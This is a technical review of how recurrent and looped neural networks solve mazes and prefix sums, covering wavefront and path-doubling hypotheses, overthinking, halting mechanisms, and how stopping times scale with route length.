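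Lookahead is the length of the shorter path, because a solver can find the answer either by reaching the goal or by ruling out the alternatives. For a stopping-time test, the test set must record both lengths, because starts with the same lookahead can take different numbers of iterations. If the goal is 10 moves away and the dead end is 30 cells long, the lookahead is 10, a flood takes 10 iterations, and filling takes 30. If the goal is 30 moves away and the dead end is 10 cells long, the lookahead is still 10, but a flood takes 30 iterations and filling takes 10.

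### Logarithmic growth in networks with global connections

In a transformer, attention can combine the two records that path doubling needs, however far apart their cells are. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with 17 initial layers, a two-layer block repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, and one final layer can decide whether two of n points are connected. The construction also needs n³ blank positions in the input as working space. For the 51-cell maze, this means six repetitions and 132,651 blank positions. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for a single repeated layer. That layer needs 1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉ loops, where D here is the longest distance between any two connected points, and the answer stays correct if it runs for more. The proof requires every position to attend to every other, so it doesn't cover models in which each position attends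 only to earlier ones, as in most language models.

Logarithmic growth may also be the slowest such networks can achieve. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a number of layers proportional to log D is enough to find the connected parts of a graph. They also show that transformers of limited width need about that many layers when distances are large, if a common conjecture about parallel computing holds. The conjecture is that machines with limited memory need a logarithmic number of rounds to tell one ring of points from two rings half as long. By contrast, the number of layers in a graph neural network must grow as a power of the graph's size.

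These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The training experiments are narrower. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models to keep track of a sequence of permutations of five objects, which involves no graph. Each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers. Sanford and colleagues used a task in which the model finds the last earlier occurrence of a letter, reads the letter after it, and repeats the lookup with that letter, for k steps in total. Four-layer models succeeded for k up to 4, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. The attention patterns in the trained models also resembled the intermediate results of the theoretical construction.

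Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, study the task closest to solving a maze. In their simplified transformer, each layer joins three known stretches instead of two, so L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L connections and no longer. By this count the 20-move route needs three layers. Trained models with two and three layers were reliable up to distances of 9 and 27 respectively, but not beyond. But training didn't always produce this method. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random graphs was almost perfect on similar graphs but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate ten-point chains, although no distance in them exceeded 9. The paper attributes this failure to a shortcut of judging two points connected if both have many neighbours, which training favours when too many graphs contain distances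 beyond the model's reach. A model trained without those graphs solved the chains.

Saparov and colleagues identified which attention operations in trained six-layer models affected the answer. For almost all of the inputs they examined, they could trace a series of steps in which the model merged the set of points reachable from one point with the set reachable from another. This is roughly path doubling, but many of the steps didn't merge the largest sets available, so the reach didn't double at every layer. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14 but nothing larger. Training usually failed on larger graphs, and adding parameters didn't help.

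In all these training experiments each layer had its own weights, so they show how many layers a model needs, not how many times a trained model must repeat one block. Experiments with repeated blocks give less support for doubling. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained transformers to follow a chain of connections for eight steps with a block that ran either eight times or six. The six-loop model advanced faster in some loops than in others, but doubling would have covered the eight steps in three loops. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained looped transformers on 32-bit prefix sums, and those whose loop budget grew only with the logarithm of the string's length failed on all longer strings.

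Logarithmic growth is possible for a looped network with attention, but training may well produce a slower algorithm. The DRC's pool-and-inject connection probably carries too little information about position to join many separate stretches of path.

Experimenters need long routes to distinguish doubling from linear growth. Doubling takes 2, 3, 4 and 5 iterations on routes of 4, 8, 16 and 24 moves, and a straight line with a slope of 0.15 iterations per move fits all four points to within half an iteration. At 160 moves, the same line predicts about 25 iterations, while doubling takes 8.

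## Maze networks run for more iterations than in training

In 2021 Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested them on 10,000 mazes of size 13×13. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations. Running them for five more iterations, with the same weights, raised this to over 70%.

On 9×9 mazes, extra iterations lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point. The lack of improvement would be expected if a wavefront had already covered the short routes by the end of a normal run. The wavefront hypothesis also predicts that the larger mazes a network solves only with the extra five iterations should be the ones with the longest routes. The paper reports accuracy only for the whole test set, so its results don't show whether this happened.

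The researchers took the network's output mask from the iteration with the highest confidence, averaged over all pixels, rather than from the last iteration. A longer run therefore gave them more masks to choose from, and a later, incorrect mask could replace a correct one only if its average confidence was higher.

Such mistakes occurred in one of the paper's examples. A network trained with six iterations output two possible routes from the red square at iteration 4 and the correct mask at iterations 7 and 8. A few pixels flipped at iteration 9, so this maze has no stopping time within the nine iterations shown.

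### Overthinking, recall and progressive loss

When a recurrent network runs for far more iterations than in training, it loses answers it already had. Arpit Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues named this problem overthinking, and in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) they changed both the network and its training to prevent it.

Recall changes the network by adding a layer that feeds in the original maze at every iteration. Without recall, the network's internal state holds the only copy of the maze, and small errors can build up over hundreds of iterations until that copy is useless.

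The change to the training is progressive loss. For each batch of mazes, the training program draws a random number n from 0 to 29 and a random number k from 1 to 30 − n. It runs the network for n iterations, treats the resulting state as a new starting point, and runs k more. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error at the end, taking only the last k iterations into account. If n = 12 and k = 9, for instance, the network has to turn a half-finished answer into a correct one in nine iterations. Because n varies, the network can't rely on a step that works only at one particular iteration. The full training loss is

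loss = (1 − α) · (error after a full run of 30 iterations) + α · (error after n + k iterations).

The best maze networks used α = 0.01, while the prefix-sum networks used α = 1, which removes the first term. The random starting point seems to help, since always setting n to 0 lowered accuracy on 512-bit strings from 97.1% to 90.3%.

Every maze network was trained on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 iterations. The table gives each group's highest average accuracy and the iteration at which it occurred (the peak iteration).

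| Network | 13×13: peak iteration | 13×13: accuracy | 59×59: peak iteration | 59×59: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 40 | 85.6% | none | 0% |
| No recall, progressive loss | 38 | 86.1% | none | 0% |
| Recall | 94 | 99.9% | 999 | 82.7% |
| Recall, progressive loss | 70 | 99.9% | 984 | 97.3% |

Neither the networks without recall nor feed-forward networks as deep as a 30-iteration recurrent network solved any 59×59 mazes. The averages leave out networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy in training, which included about one in five of the maze networks with recall.

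The researchers also tested 100 mazes of size 201×201, for which they report 2,000 iterations. The networks solved 74 of them. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven.

The largest example is one 801×801 maze. The paper's text gives 20,000 as the number of iterations the network took to solve it, but a caption gives 10,000. Both give the depth as 100,004 layers, which fits only the larger number (5 · 20,000 + 4 = 100,004). Schwarzschild's dissertation, *Deep Thinking Systems* (2023), repeats both iteration counts.

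These results show that a network trained on tiny mazes can use hundreds or thousands of additional iterations, but not how the number it needs depends on route length.

### Prefix sums as a one-dimensional control

In the prefix-sum task, each output bit gives the parity of the input up to that position. The task is a useful control because information has to travel exactly the length of the string.

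For networks with recall and progressive loss, the peak moved from iteration 26 on 48-bit strings to iteration 237 on 512-bit strings. The strings are 10.7 times as long and the peak comes 9.1 times as late. Putting both points into T = a + L/v gives

v = (512 − 48) / (237 − 26) ≈ 2.2 bits per iteration,

with an overhead a of about 4 iterations. The overhead explains why the peak grows by a slightly smaller factor than the strings. For networks with recall alone, the peak moved from 46 to 466, which gives 1.1 bits per iteration and an overhead of about 3.

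Two points can't confirm that the growth is linear, but they can rule out much slower growth. Parallel computers can find prefix sums with a version of path doubling, in which each position combines its value with the one immediately to its left, then with those two, four and eight places away, and so on. After r rounds, each position holds the parity of up to 2^r bits, so 48 bits take 6 rounds and 512 bits take 9. If the networks' iterations had grown by the same factor, the peak would have moved from 26 to 39. Growth with the square root of the length would have put it at about 85.

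The networks could not have achieved either figure, because their local filters need at least 102 iterations for 512 bits. Their failure to learn the logarithmic algorithm is therefore evidence about the architecture, not about what training favours. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues described roughly linear scaling as reasonable for networks with ordinary filters, and left open whether other designs could learn an algorithm that scales with the square root or the logarithm.

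Networks trained to process 44-bit strings in 10 iterations were also tested on shorter strings, and they solved every 16-bit test string after only 4 iterations. With four layers per iteration and four outside the loop, the minimum is 10 iterations for 44 bits and 3 for 16 bits. The networks therefore had no spare iterations in training, and they worked close to the maximum speed on shorter strings too.

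### What a peak iteration measures

Let A(k) be the fraction of test mazes with a correct mask at iteration k. If the network never changes a correct mask, A(k) is the fraction of mazes whose stopping time is at most k, and it rises until the network has solved the last maze it can. The peak iteration is then the stopping time of the slowest solvable maze in the test set, so we can infer little from it about a typical maze.

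The difference is large. Bansal and colleagues also report the average number of iterations to a solution for some of their networks on 13×13 mazes:

| Network | Average iterations to solution | Peak iteration |
|---|---|---|
| No recall | 27.7 | 40 |
| Recall | 23.5 | 94 |
| Recall, progressive loss | 22.1 | 70 |

The two kinds of network with recall differ by 1.4 iterations on average, but their accuracy peaks 24 iterations apart. The network without recall is the slowest on average, yet its accuracy peaks earliest. It changes some of its correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy peaks when it starts doing this faster than it solves new mazes. The peak therefore measures something different in networks that overthink than in networks that don't.

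The iteration at which accuracy peaks also depends on the size of the test set, since the slowest maze in a set of 10,000 usually takes more iterations to solve than the slowest in a set of 100. Once accuracy has levelled off, a few mazes determine where the peak falls. In a set of 10,000, one maze changes the accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The prefix-sum networks with progressive loss had passed 97% after about 200 iterations, but reached their peak of 97.1% at iteration 237.

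The peaks on 59×59 mazes, at 984 and 999 iterations, may also depend on where testing stopped. In Schwarzschild's dissertation, the plot for these mazes has labels at 250, 500 and 750 iterations and seems to end at about 1,000. If so, both peaks are almost at the end of the tested range. A longer test might have moved them, because a curve that is still rising slowly has its maximum at the end of the range, and a flat curve with small fluctuations can have it anywhere. The same may be true of the peak at 466 iterations on 512-bit strings, where the plot's labels stop at 500. The estimate of 1.1 bits per iteration is therefore less certain than the estimate of 2.2.

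For mazes, the best networks' peak moved from 70 to 984 iterations, a factor of 14, when the lattice grew from 7×7 to 30×30 cells. The lattice's side became 4.3 times as long and its area 18.4 times as large. Because routes in such mazes wind a great deal, their typical length may well have grown by a factor between these two. But the paper doesn't give route lengths for either test set, so iterations could have grown in proportion to solution length, faster, or more slowly.

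The networks solved the largest mazes when run for 2,000 and 20,000 iterations, but the correct masks may have appeared much earlier, so these figures are even less suitable for estimating a speed.

The average of 22.1 iterations is a better starting point, though it combines routes of very different lengths. In a 13×13 maze, six iterations are enough for every pixel to affect every other, so most of the iterations must do something other than widen the receptive field. There is no corresponding average for 59×59 mazes, so we can't use it to determine how the number of iterations grows with maze size.

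### Changing the problem after the network has solved it

Researchers can also keep the size of a problem fixed and vary how far new information has to travel. Bansal and colleagues did this with prefix sums. They ran a network on a 48-bit string for 50 iterations, by which time its output was correct. Then they flipped one input bit and counted the iterations until the output was correct again. Flipping bit 10 reverses every output bit from the 10th to the 48th, while flipping bit 45 reverses only the last four. The recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved later in the string.

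Recovery times are better evidence of a front than the peak iterations, because the network and the length of the string stay the same and only the distance to the end varies. If the network recomputed the whole string after every change, recovery would take equally long for all positions. If it used the doubling algorithm, recovery would take about one round more after flipping the first bit than after flipping a bit in the middle, because 48 bits take 6 rounds and 24 bits take 5. A linear decline in recovery time fits a correction that moves along the string at a steady speed.

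The experiment used strings, which have no walls, so it can't show whether a front in a maze would follow the corridors. For mazes, the researchers tried only one small change, moving the end of the route two steps closer to the start after 50 iterations. The networks with recall corrected their masks in very few iterations. However, the new route was the old one without its last two squares, so the networks only had to change a small part of the mask. Almost any procedure that starts from the existing answer, including dead-end filling, could do this quickly. A more informative experiment would move the goal from one long branch to another and vary the length of the branches. If a front carries the correction, recovery should take longer when the branches are longer.

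In another test, the researchers ran networks on one 13×13 maze for 50 iterations and then replaced their internal state with the state from a different maze. Networks with recall and progressive loss still solved the maze they were receiving as input, taking 28.8 iterations on average, compared with 22.1 from the usual starting state. With recall alone, the average rose from 23.5 to 33.9 iterations, and accuracy fell to 97%. Networks without recall couldn't recover, since they had no other record of the original maze.

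The recovery rules out the simplest form of flooding, in which every cell keeps the lowest number it has received so far, because a low number left over from the other maze would stay there permanently. This doesn't happen under a slightly different rule, in which the start stays at 0 and every other open cell replaces its own number with 1 + the lowest number among its open neighbours. Leftover numbers then rise from round to round, and a cell that is d moves from the start has the right number after d rounds, as in a fresh flood. If these networks use a wavefront, it must be able to erase old results.

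The researchers also tried to make networks faster by penalizing run time during training, with errors counting for more at later iterations. In this preliminary experiment, the networks reached over 99% accuracy in training and solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes, but none of the 59×59 ones. On 512-bit prefix sums they reached 72.5%, compared with 97.1% for progressive loss. If the penalty had only made the front faster, the networks should have done at least as well on large mazes. It may have favoured methods that finish early on 9×9 mazes but fail on long routes. The paper gives no iteration counts for these networks, so it isn't clear that they were faster.

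### Tests of whether networks settle

Later work based a measure on the experiment with swapped states. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) studied networks that iterate until their internal state stops changing. They call a network path-independent if it ends up in the same state wherever it starts. The rule x → (x + 1)/2 has this property, because repeating it leads to 1 from any starting number. The rule x → x + 1 doesn't, because its result depends on the starting number and the number of repetitions.

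To measure path independence, the researchers let a network settle on one problem from its usual starting state, then had it solve the same problem again from the final state for a different problem. They scored how closely the two results pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Across several tasks, networks with higher scores did better when they ran for far longer than in training. The relation also held when the researchers changed the training. Starting from random noise or running for a random number of iterations during training improved accuracy on harder prefix sums, while directly penalizing agreement between the two results reduced accuracy.

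These experiments support the idea behind progressive loss, but they provide little evidence about speed. Anil and colleagues trained on 9×9 mazes and plotted accuracy against maze size. For prefix sums, they plotted accuracy against the number of iterations but averaged over strings of different lengths, which hides any relation between length and iterations. A network that settles has a well-defined final answer and, if that answer is correct, a stopping time, but it could settle after any number of iterations.

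In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) looked for a way to guarantee that a network would settle. They first found that the networks with recall were less reliable than the earlier results suggest. With 32 channels per layer instead of the original 400, only 2 of 30 such networks exceeded 90% accuracy on 512-bit prefix sums. They then limited the size of the weights so that each iteration shrinks the distance between any two internal states by a factor K below 1, which makes repeated iterations lead to the same final state from every starting point. With this limit and several smaller changes, 28 of 30 networks exceeded 90%.

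The guarantee can conflict with the need to carry information a long way. Over 100 iterations, a difference between two states shrinks to less than 1/30,000 of its size if K is 0.9, but about 37% of it can remain if K is 0.99. A wavefront in a large maze has to keep its signal for hundreds of iterations, so K must be very close to 1. Bear and colleagues chose a K very close to 1 for a similar reason, because local filters need many iterations to gather information from distant parts of the problem.

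Their maze networks trained on 17×17 mazes and extrapolated to 33×33. Training on 9×9 mazes, as in the earlier work, often produced trivial solutions that failed on larger ones. This agrees with the calculation that a front is hard to distinguish from other methods in small mazes. The paper plots accuracy against iterations only for 33×33 mazes, so it doesn't show how the number of iterations required changes with maze size.

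The paper reports two iteration budgets for the travelling salesperson problem, in which the network has to find a short round trip through a set of cities. The networks ran for 45 iterations with 15 cities and for 120 with 30. The researchers describe this as growth in proportion to n log n for n cities. But they chose these budgets themselves, so the increase from 45 to 120 doesn't measure how many iterations the networks needed.

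### Attention that follows the route, and harder problems of the same size

Some newer maze solvers return a list of moves instead of a mask, and use attention to select parts of the picture. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) trains such a network to output up to 100 moves from the start. The network's average attention moves along the route from one iteration to the next. When the network ran for twice as many iterations as in training, its attention continued along the route past the 100th move. This looks more like tracing a path than like a spreading wavefront, since the attention follows one route and doesn't enter every corridor. Tracing a path would also take more iterations for longer routes. The paper shows the attention's movement in example mazes but doesn't give a measured relation between iterations and route length.

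Running a network for a fixed number of iterations can hide a relation between path length and the iterations needed. The network in *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) always runs for 50 iterations on 39×39 mazes and proposes a complete route of 100 moves at each one. Its accuracy after 50 iterations doesn't show whether it solved short routes earlier than long ones. To finish a 100-move route, it has to work out an average of two moves per iteration. A single step of attention can cover several moves because the first layers reduce the maze to a 10×10 grid of summaries, each covering a patch about four squares wide.

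*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between making the input larger and making a problem of the same size require more steps. In one task, networks had to decide which points of a graph can be reached from a given point. Networks trained on small graphs failed completely on larger ones. When the graphs always had 16 points but the test graphs contained longer paths than those in training, the networks that settled got 92% of the examples entirely right.

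However, that result doesn't show whether the networks can use extra iterations. The longest paths had 12 connections, so the 16 iterations used in training were already enough at one connection per iteration. The researchers also warn that the internal state of almost any recurrent network takes longer to settle on harder problems, so they count a longer settling time as useful only if the final answer is correct.

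Their addition task fits the wavefront prediction more closely. The networks added two 32-bit numbers, and the researchers varied how far a carry had to travel, from 2 places to 28. In 0111 + 0001, for example, the carry from the last digit passes through every 1 in the first number. All inputs had the same size, so only carry length made some additions harder. A small recurrent network with attention solved 82% of the additions in the first group with longer carries than in training. The number of iterations it took to reach its final answer nearly matched the carry length. The network seems to have learned to move the carry about one place per iteration, even though attention would have allowed it to skip many places at once.

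## Stopping times and path length, maze by maze

A sharper test plots each maze's stopping time against its solution length. If the network computes by wavefront, the points should lie near a straight line. Unlike the peak iteration, this plot doesn't depend on the slowest maze in the test set. If all the mazes are the same size, it can also help distinguish a flood from dead-end filling.

### Deciding when a network has finished

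Checking the output against the correct mask after every iteration requires no change to the network. However, mazes that the network does not solve within the iteration budget have no stopping time, and leaving them out can bias the slope. Suppose the stopping time for a route of L moves averages 5 + L iterations but varies between mazes, and the budget is 30 iterations. The network will then solve only the unusually fast mazes among those with 28-move routes, so a line fitted to the solved mazes will be too flat.

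Other methods let the network stop by itself. In adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves introduced in 2016, the network learns when to halt. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, added this mechanism to recurrent convolutional networks. At each iteration, a small extra layer computes a halting score from the network's state:

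pₜ = σ(the maximum of halt(hₜ₋₁) over all positions).

Here hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous iteration, "halt" is the extra convolutional layer, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network halts once its scores add up to almost 1:

t_halt = the smallest t for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small constant. With scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the running total is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, so the network halts at iteration 5. Its answer comes from a weighted sum of all the states up to that point, with the halting scores as weights.

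Training also includes a "ponder cost" that encourages the network to halt early. A higher ponder cost can make the network halt earlier, so the slope of the halting step against route length may not equal 1/v, the inverse of the propagation speed. The halting layer can also respond to anything in the state that predicted difficulty during training, such as two fronts meeting in a corridor or just the size of the picture.

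A simpler method is to stop when the state hardly changes any more. Veerabadran and colleagues tried this with a network called hConvGRU, stopping it once the average change between two successive states fell below a tenth of the change between the first two. It solved 50% of 19×19 mazes this way, compared with 16% when they ran it only for as many iterations as in training. But they note that someone has to choose the threshold by hand, and that some networks never settle, for example because their state cycles. They also point out that a maze network often outputs an all-black mask for the first few iterations, so its answer can look settled before it has found any of the route.

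A wavefront creates another problem for this method. A 19×19 maze has 361 squares. If the first iteration changes all of them, and the front later changes only a few at a time by a similar amount, the average change falls below a tenth while the front is still moving.

Iteration can also stop when the answer, rather than the internal state, is stable. *AdaLoop* (2026) does this with models that answer questions about images. With one of its three base models, the average stopping time was 2.11 iterations for easy questions and 2.17 for medium ones, out of a maximum of 3. A range this narrow can show that harder questions take longer, but not how the time grows with difficulty.

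### Halting steps and route length

Veerabadran and colleagues trained their networks on equal numbers of 9×9 and 15×15 mazes and tested them on 19×19 and 25×25 ones. Their most accurate network, LocRNN, is based on a model of how cells in the visual cortex follow contours. It solved 87% of the 19×19 mazes and 50% of the 25×25 ones. ConvGRU, a more conventional recurrent network, solved 75% and 47%. For these larger mazes, the researchers plotted each maze's halting step against its route length in pixels. They describe a strong positive correlation for both networks but give no coefficient or slope.

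The slope would have been useful because LocRNN's filters limit how fast information can travel. The maze version applies 5×5 filters once per iteration, which carry information at most two pixels. Neighbouring lattice cells are four pixels apart, so a front needs two iterations per move in a straight corridor, but only one in a staircase-shaped corridor, where it can cut every corner. A slope below one iteration per move would therefore have ruled out a front that travels the whole route.

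The study also doesn't separate solution length from maze size. If a network always halted at iteration 20 on 19×19 mazes and at iteration 30 on 25×25 ones, its halting step wouldn't depend on the route within either size, but a plot of both sizes together would still slope upwards because larger mazes tend to have longer routes. The training set contained two picture sizes, so size could have been a useful cue for when to halt. Even if the halting step did reflect the maze's contents, a plot that mixes sizes wouldn't distinguish a flood from dead-end filling.

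The same paper's other task, PathFinder, avoids the problem of picture size because every picture measures 160×160 pixels, whatever the length of the curves. Each picture shows two long dashed curves and some shorter ones, and the network has to decide whether two discs mark the ends of the same curve. Networks trained on curves of 9, 14 and 18 segments typically halted after 4 to 6 steps on the shortest curves, while curves of 24 segments took up to 9 steps. Maps of LocRNN's activity suggest that it follows a curve from both ends and bases its answer on whether the two traces meet.

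These halting steps increase with curve length in pictures of constant size, as expected of a wavefront, but they are too coarse to show whether the growth is linear. LocRNN took 9 steps for most curves of 21 segments and most curves of 24. Logarithmic growth from 9 to 24 segments would multiply the number of steps by about 1.4, which is not far below the measured increase. The threshold on state change failed on this task, where hConvGRU did no better than guessing on the longer curves.

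### Time spent uncertain

Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, measured how long a network remains uncertain. Their network outputs a positive number αₖ for each possible answer, which represents the evidence for that answer. With K possible answers, the uncertainty at iteration t is

ε(t) = K / (α₁ + … + α_K).

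For a yes-or-no question, evidence of (1, 1) gives an uncertainty, ε, of 2/2 = 1, and evidence of (19, 1) gives 2/20 = 0.1. The researchers' measure, ξ, is the area under the curve of ε over the whole run.

If the uncertainty stays at 1 for 20 iterations and then drops to 0, ξ is 20, the same as the stopping time. But ξ is also 20 if the uncertainty stays at 0.5 for 40 iterations and then drops to 0. Because ξ depends on both how long the network is uncertain and how uncertain it is, it is only a proxy for the stopping time.

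Goetschalckx and colleagues trained the network to decide whether two marked places in a maze are connected. They adapted mazes from the work on overthinking by removing some of the connections, drew them at 144×144 pixels, and made sure the straight-line distance between the marks didn't reveal the answer. The network ran for 80 iterations and answered 99% of the test mazes correctly. For connected pairs, ξ had a correlation of 0.84 with path length and 0.39 with straight-line distance. Path length therefore accounts for about 71% of the variation in ξ, and straight-line distance for about 15%.

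Each iteration applies two 5×5 filters in turn, so the network's receptive field grows by four pixels in each direction, and information needs 36 iterations to cross the picture. If the network's uncertainty ended as soon as information from one mark could reach the other, straight-line distance should have predicted the uncertainty better than path length. Path length was the much better predictor, which suggests that the information follows the corridors. Maps of the network's activity fit this explanation, since they show activity gradually filling the corridors that contain the marks.

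This is stronger evidence for wavefront computation than the halting steps, though the task is easier because the network only has to answer yes or no. Two fronts can meet halfway, and they don't have to mark the route. The paper gives no slope, so we don't know how fast the fronts spread.

For unconnected pairs of marks, ξ correlated with the average length of the two corridor systems containing them (r = 0.56). A front may have to fill much of both systems before the network can rule out a connection.

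Correlations can reflect something else that varies with path length, but the same researchers also changed the distance directly. In a second task, a separately trained network decided whether two dots lay inside the same outlined object. The researchers placed dots in 23 new drawings so that the path between them inside the object was either straight or curved, while the straight-line distance stayed the same. The network was uncertain for longer when the path was curved, and also when the dots lay in a narrow part of the object, even though the distance within the object was the same. Path length therefore isn't the only thing that determines the time, and the spread may be slower in narrow spaces.

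### What junctions add

A depth-first walker should slow down at junctions, where it can take a wrong turn, but a flood can follow all the branches at once. Goetschalckx and colleagues tested whether the number of T-junctions on the path affected ξ after accounting for path length, and found no evidence that it did. The estimated effect was −0.23 per junction with a standard error of 0.29, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.3.

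A walker that moved one cell per iteration and took the wrong turn half the time would spend an average of at least one extra iteration per junction, since even a dead end one cell long takes two iterations to enter and leave. If it remained fully uncertain during these detours, each junction would add at least 1 to ξ on average, well outside the interval. The total number of junctions in the connected corridors made no clear difference either. The result therefore favours parallel spreading over a walk, though it is weaker evidence about dead-end filling, which depends on the depth of the dead ends rather than their number.

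According to earlier work that Goetschalckx and colleagues cite, people take longer when the route has more junctions. The network's activity may spread into several corridors at once, while a person may have to explore them one at a time.

The practice of inferring a procedure from how long it takes comes from psychology. In curve-tracing experiments, people decide whether two marks lie on the same curve, and they answer more slowly when the marks are farther apart along it. Many psychologists took this to mean that attention moves along the curve step by step. But a parallel process can produce the same times. Suppose checking one stretch of a curve takes 50 milliseconds of full attention. Someone who checks n stretches one after another needs 50n milliseconds. Someone who checks all n at once also needs 50n milliseconds if each stretch receives only 1/n of their attention. Experimenters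 therefore have to vary something other than length, such as the number of junctions, to distinguish the two processes.

### A fixed budget and routes of different lengths

Some networks have no halting mechanism. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) describes the image-classifying version of the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) in this way: it runs for the same number of iterations on every image, in training and afterwards. With such a network, experimenters can reverse the test by fixing the budget K and plotting accuracy against solution length. A wavefront that needs a + L/v iterations can finish only if

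L ≤ v · (K − a).

With an overhead of a = 5 iterations and a speed of v = 2 moves per iteration, a budget of 50 iterations is enough for routes of up to 90 moves, and a budget of 100 is enough for up to 190. Accuracy should therefore fall near this maximum length, which should increase with the budget.

Accuracy can fall with route length for reasons other than a lack of time, so a plot for a single iteration budget can't show whether time is the limit. If a network lists the moves one by one and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it completes 82% of 20-move routes and 37% of 100-move routes. More iterations would help only if they made the individual moves more reliable.

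*Continuous Thought Machines* plots accuracy against route length for 39×39 mazes. The CTM remained accurate on much longer routes than its competitors. The best of these, an LSTM (a standard type of recurrent network), began to fail after about 20 moves. It ran for 50 iterations, more than two for each of those moves, so a shortage of iterations is unlikely to explain the failure. The researchers trained both networks with a curriculum that prioritized the early moves of each route, and the LSTM never learned to continue much further.

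The CTM can output only 100 moves, so for longer routes the researchers moved the start to the last valid position on its proposed route and ran it again. With these restarts, it solved 39×39 mazes almost perfectly at any route length but did less well on 99×99 mazes. A route of 250 moves takes at least three runs of 75 iterations each, so the total number of iterations grows with route length. This growth comes from the restarts and doesn't show how the network solves each part of the route.

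The Continuous Memory Machine (CMM) adds a long-term memory to the CTM. In *Continuous Memory Machines*, the average whole-maze accuracy on 39×39 mazes was 61.6% for the CMM and 37.4% for a newly trained CTM, both with 50 iterations. The CMM's advantage was greatest on long routes. Because both models had the same number of iterations, we can't tell from this result whether the CMM advances farther per iteration or makes fewer mistakes.

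The averages are also uncertain, because each comes from only three training runs with very different results:

| Network | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM | 18.2% | 82.0% | 12.0% | 37.4% |
| CMM | 71.3% | 22.8% | 90.7% | 61.6% |

The best CTM did better than two of the three CMMs. For each maze, the researchers used the route from the iteration at which the network was most certain. Plotting that iteration against route length would make the same experiment a direct test for wavefront computation, though certainty about all 100 moves might peak late even in mazes with short routes.

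The same distinction applies to other recurrent reasoning models, such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, which researchers have tested on a set of difficult mazes called Maze-Hard. To test for a wavefront, one would need the number of steps for each maze, or the accuracy by route length under at least two step budgets, because overall accuracy on those mazes isn't evidence either way.

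### Following one route or filling every corridor

The CMM's attention follows the route, as the CTM's does, which is a different process from a flood. In the earlier maze with a junction J halfway along the route, a flood enters the dead-end branch and the rest of the route simultaneously, so it has two fronts. A tracer has only one active place, which moves from J towards the goal. At one cell per iteration, both reach a goal 20 moves away in iteration 20, so a plot of stopping times wouldn't distinguish them, but a map of the network's activity could.

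A tracer that always turns the right way at J needs some source of information about the branches. Several convolutional layers process the whole picture before the CTM's first iteration, and they may already rule out short dead ends. The network could also compare branches in its internal state, which attention maps don't show. The arrows in the published pictures could also hide some exploration, because they mark the average position of the network's attention. If it attended equally to two branches, the arrow would point somewhere between them.

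The training may also have encouraged the network to work outwards from the start. For the CMM, the training error counted only up to 25 moves beyond the part of the route that the network already had right. The network therefore learns the early moves first, although it doesn't have to compute them first. On a version of the prefix-sum task with 64 inputs, a CTM with 100 iterations attended to the string from beginning to end, while one with 75 iterations attended in reverse. The order of attention can therefore differ between networks trained on the same problem, and the iteration budget may be one of the causes.

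### A possible positive control

If a network shows no relation between stopping time and path length, a poor measure of stopping time could be the reason. Testing the measure on a positive control, a network already known to compute by wavefront, would help to check this. *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) proposes a design that might serve as the control. It describes planning as a wave from the goal that meets a wave from the present position. The network runs until its state stops changing, and the paper reports that it finds shortest paths in mazes with 64 times the area of those in training. The paper is an unreviewed preprint dated 10 November 2026, and this report has no independent evidence for its results.

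A network that worked exactly as He and Wu's theory describes could still appear to fail the test if the experimenter recorded only its halting time. Its waves might keep spreading into deep dead ends long after they had met on the route.

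## Dead-end filling, a different process with similar scaling

One of the best maze networks probably fills in dead ends until only the route is left, rather than flooding outward from the start or the goal. Its intermediate outputs and its mistakes on mazes with loops suggest this. Dead ends tend to get deeper as mazes get larger, so such a network also needs more iterations on larger mazes.

### Watching dead ends close

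In February 2023, a researcher looking for small examples of mesa-optimizers trained the network design from *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* on 9×9 mazes. The researcher ran the network on one 33×33 maze and inferred its procedure from plots of its output after each of 40 iterations. The network seemed to mark dead ends black and the start and goal white, and then to spread both colours along the corridors. At a junction, the spreading paused until all corridors but one had a colour. The junction then turned black if those corridors were all black and white otherwise, and its colour spread into the last corridor. The researcher learned only afterwards that dead-end filling was already a known method.

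The procedure differs slightly from dead-end filling because it spreads white from the start and the goal. Taken literally, the procedure would fail on the earlier example maze, where S and G are each 10 moves from the junction J and a 30-cell dead end branches off at J. White would reach J from both sides in iteration 10 and continue into the dead end, most of which would still be unfilled. The network must therefore do something slightly different at such junctions.

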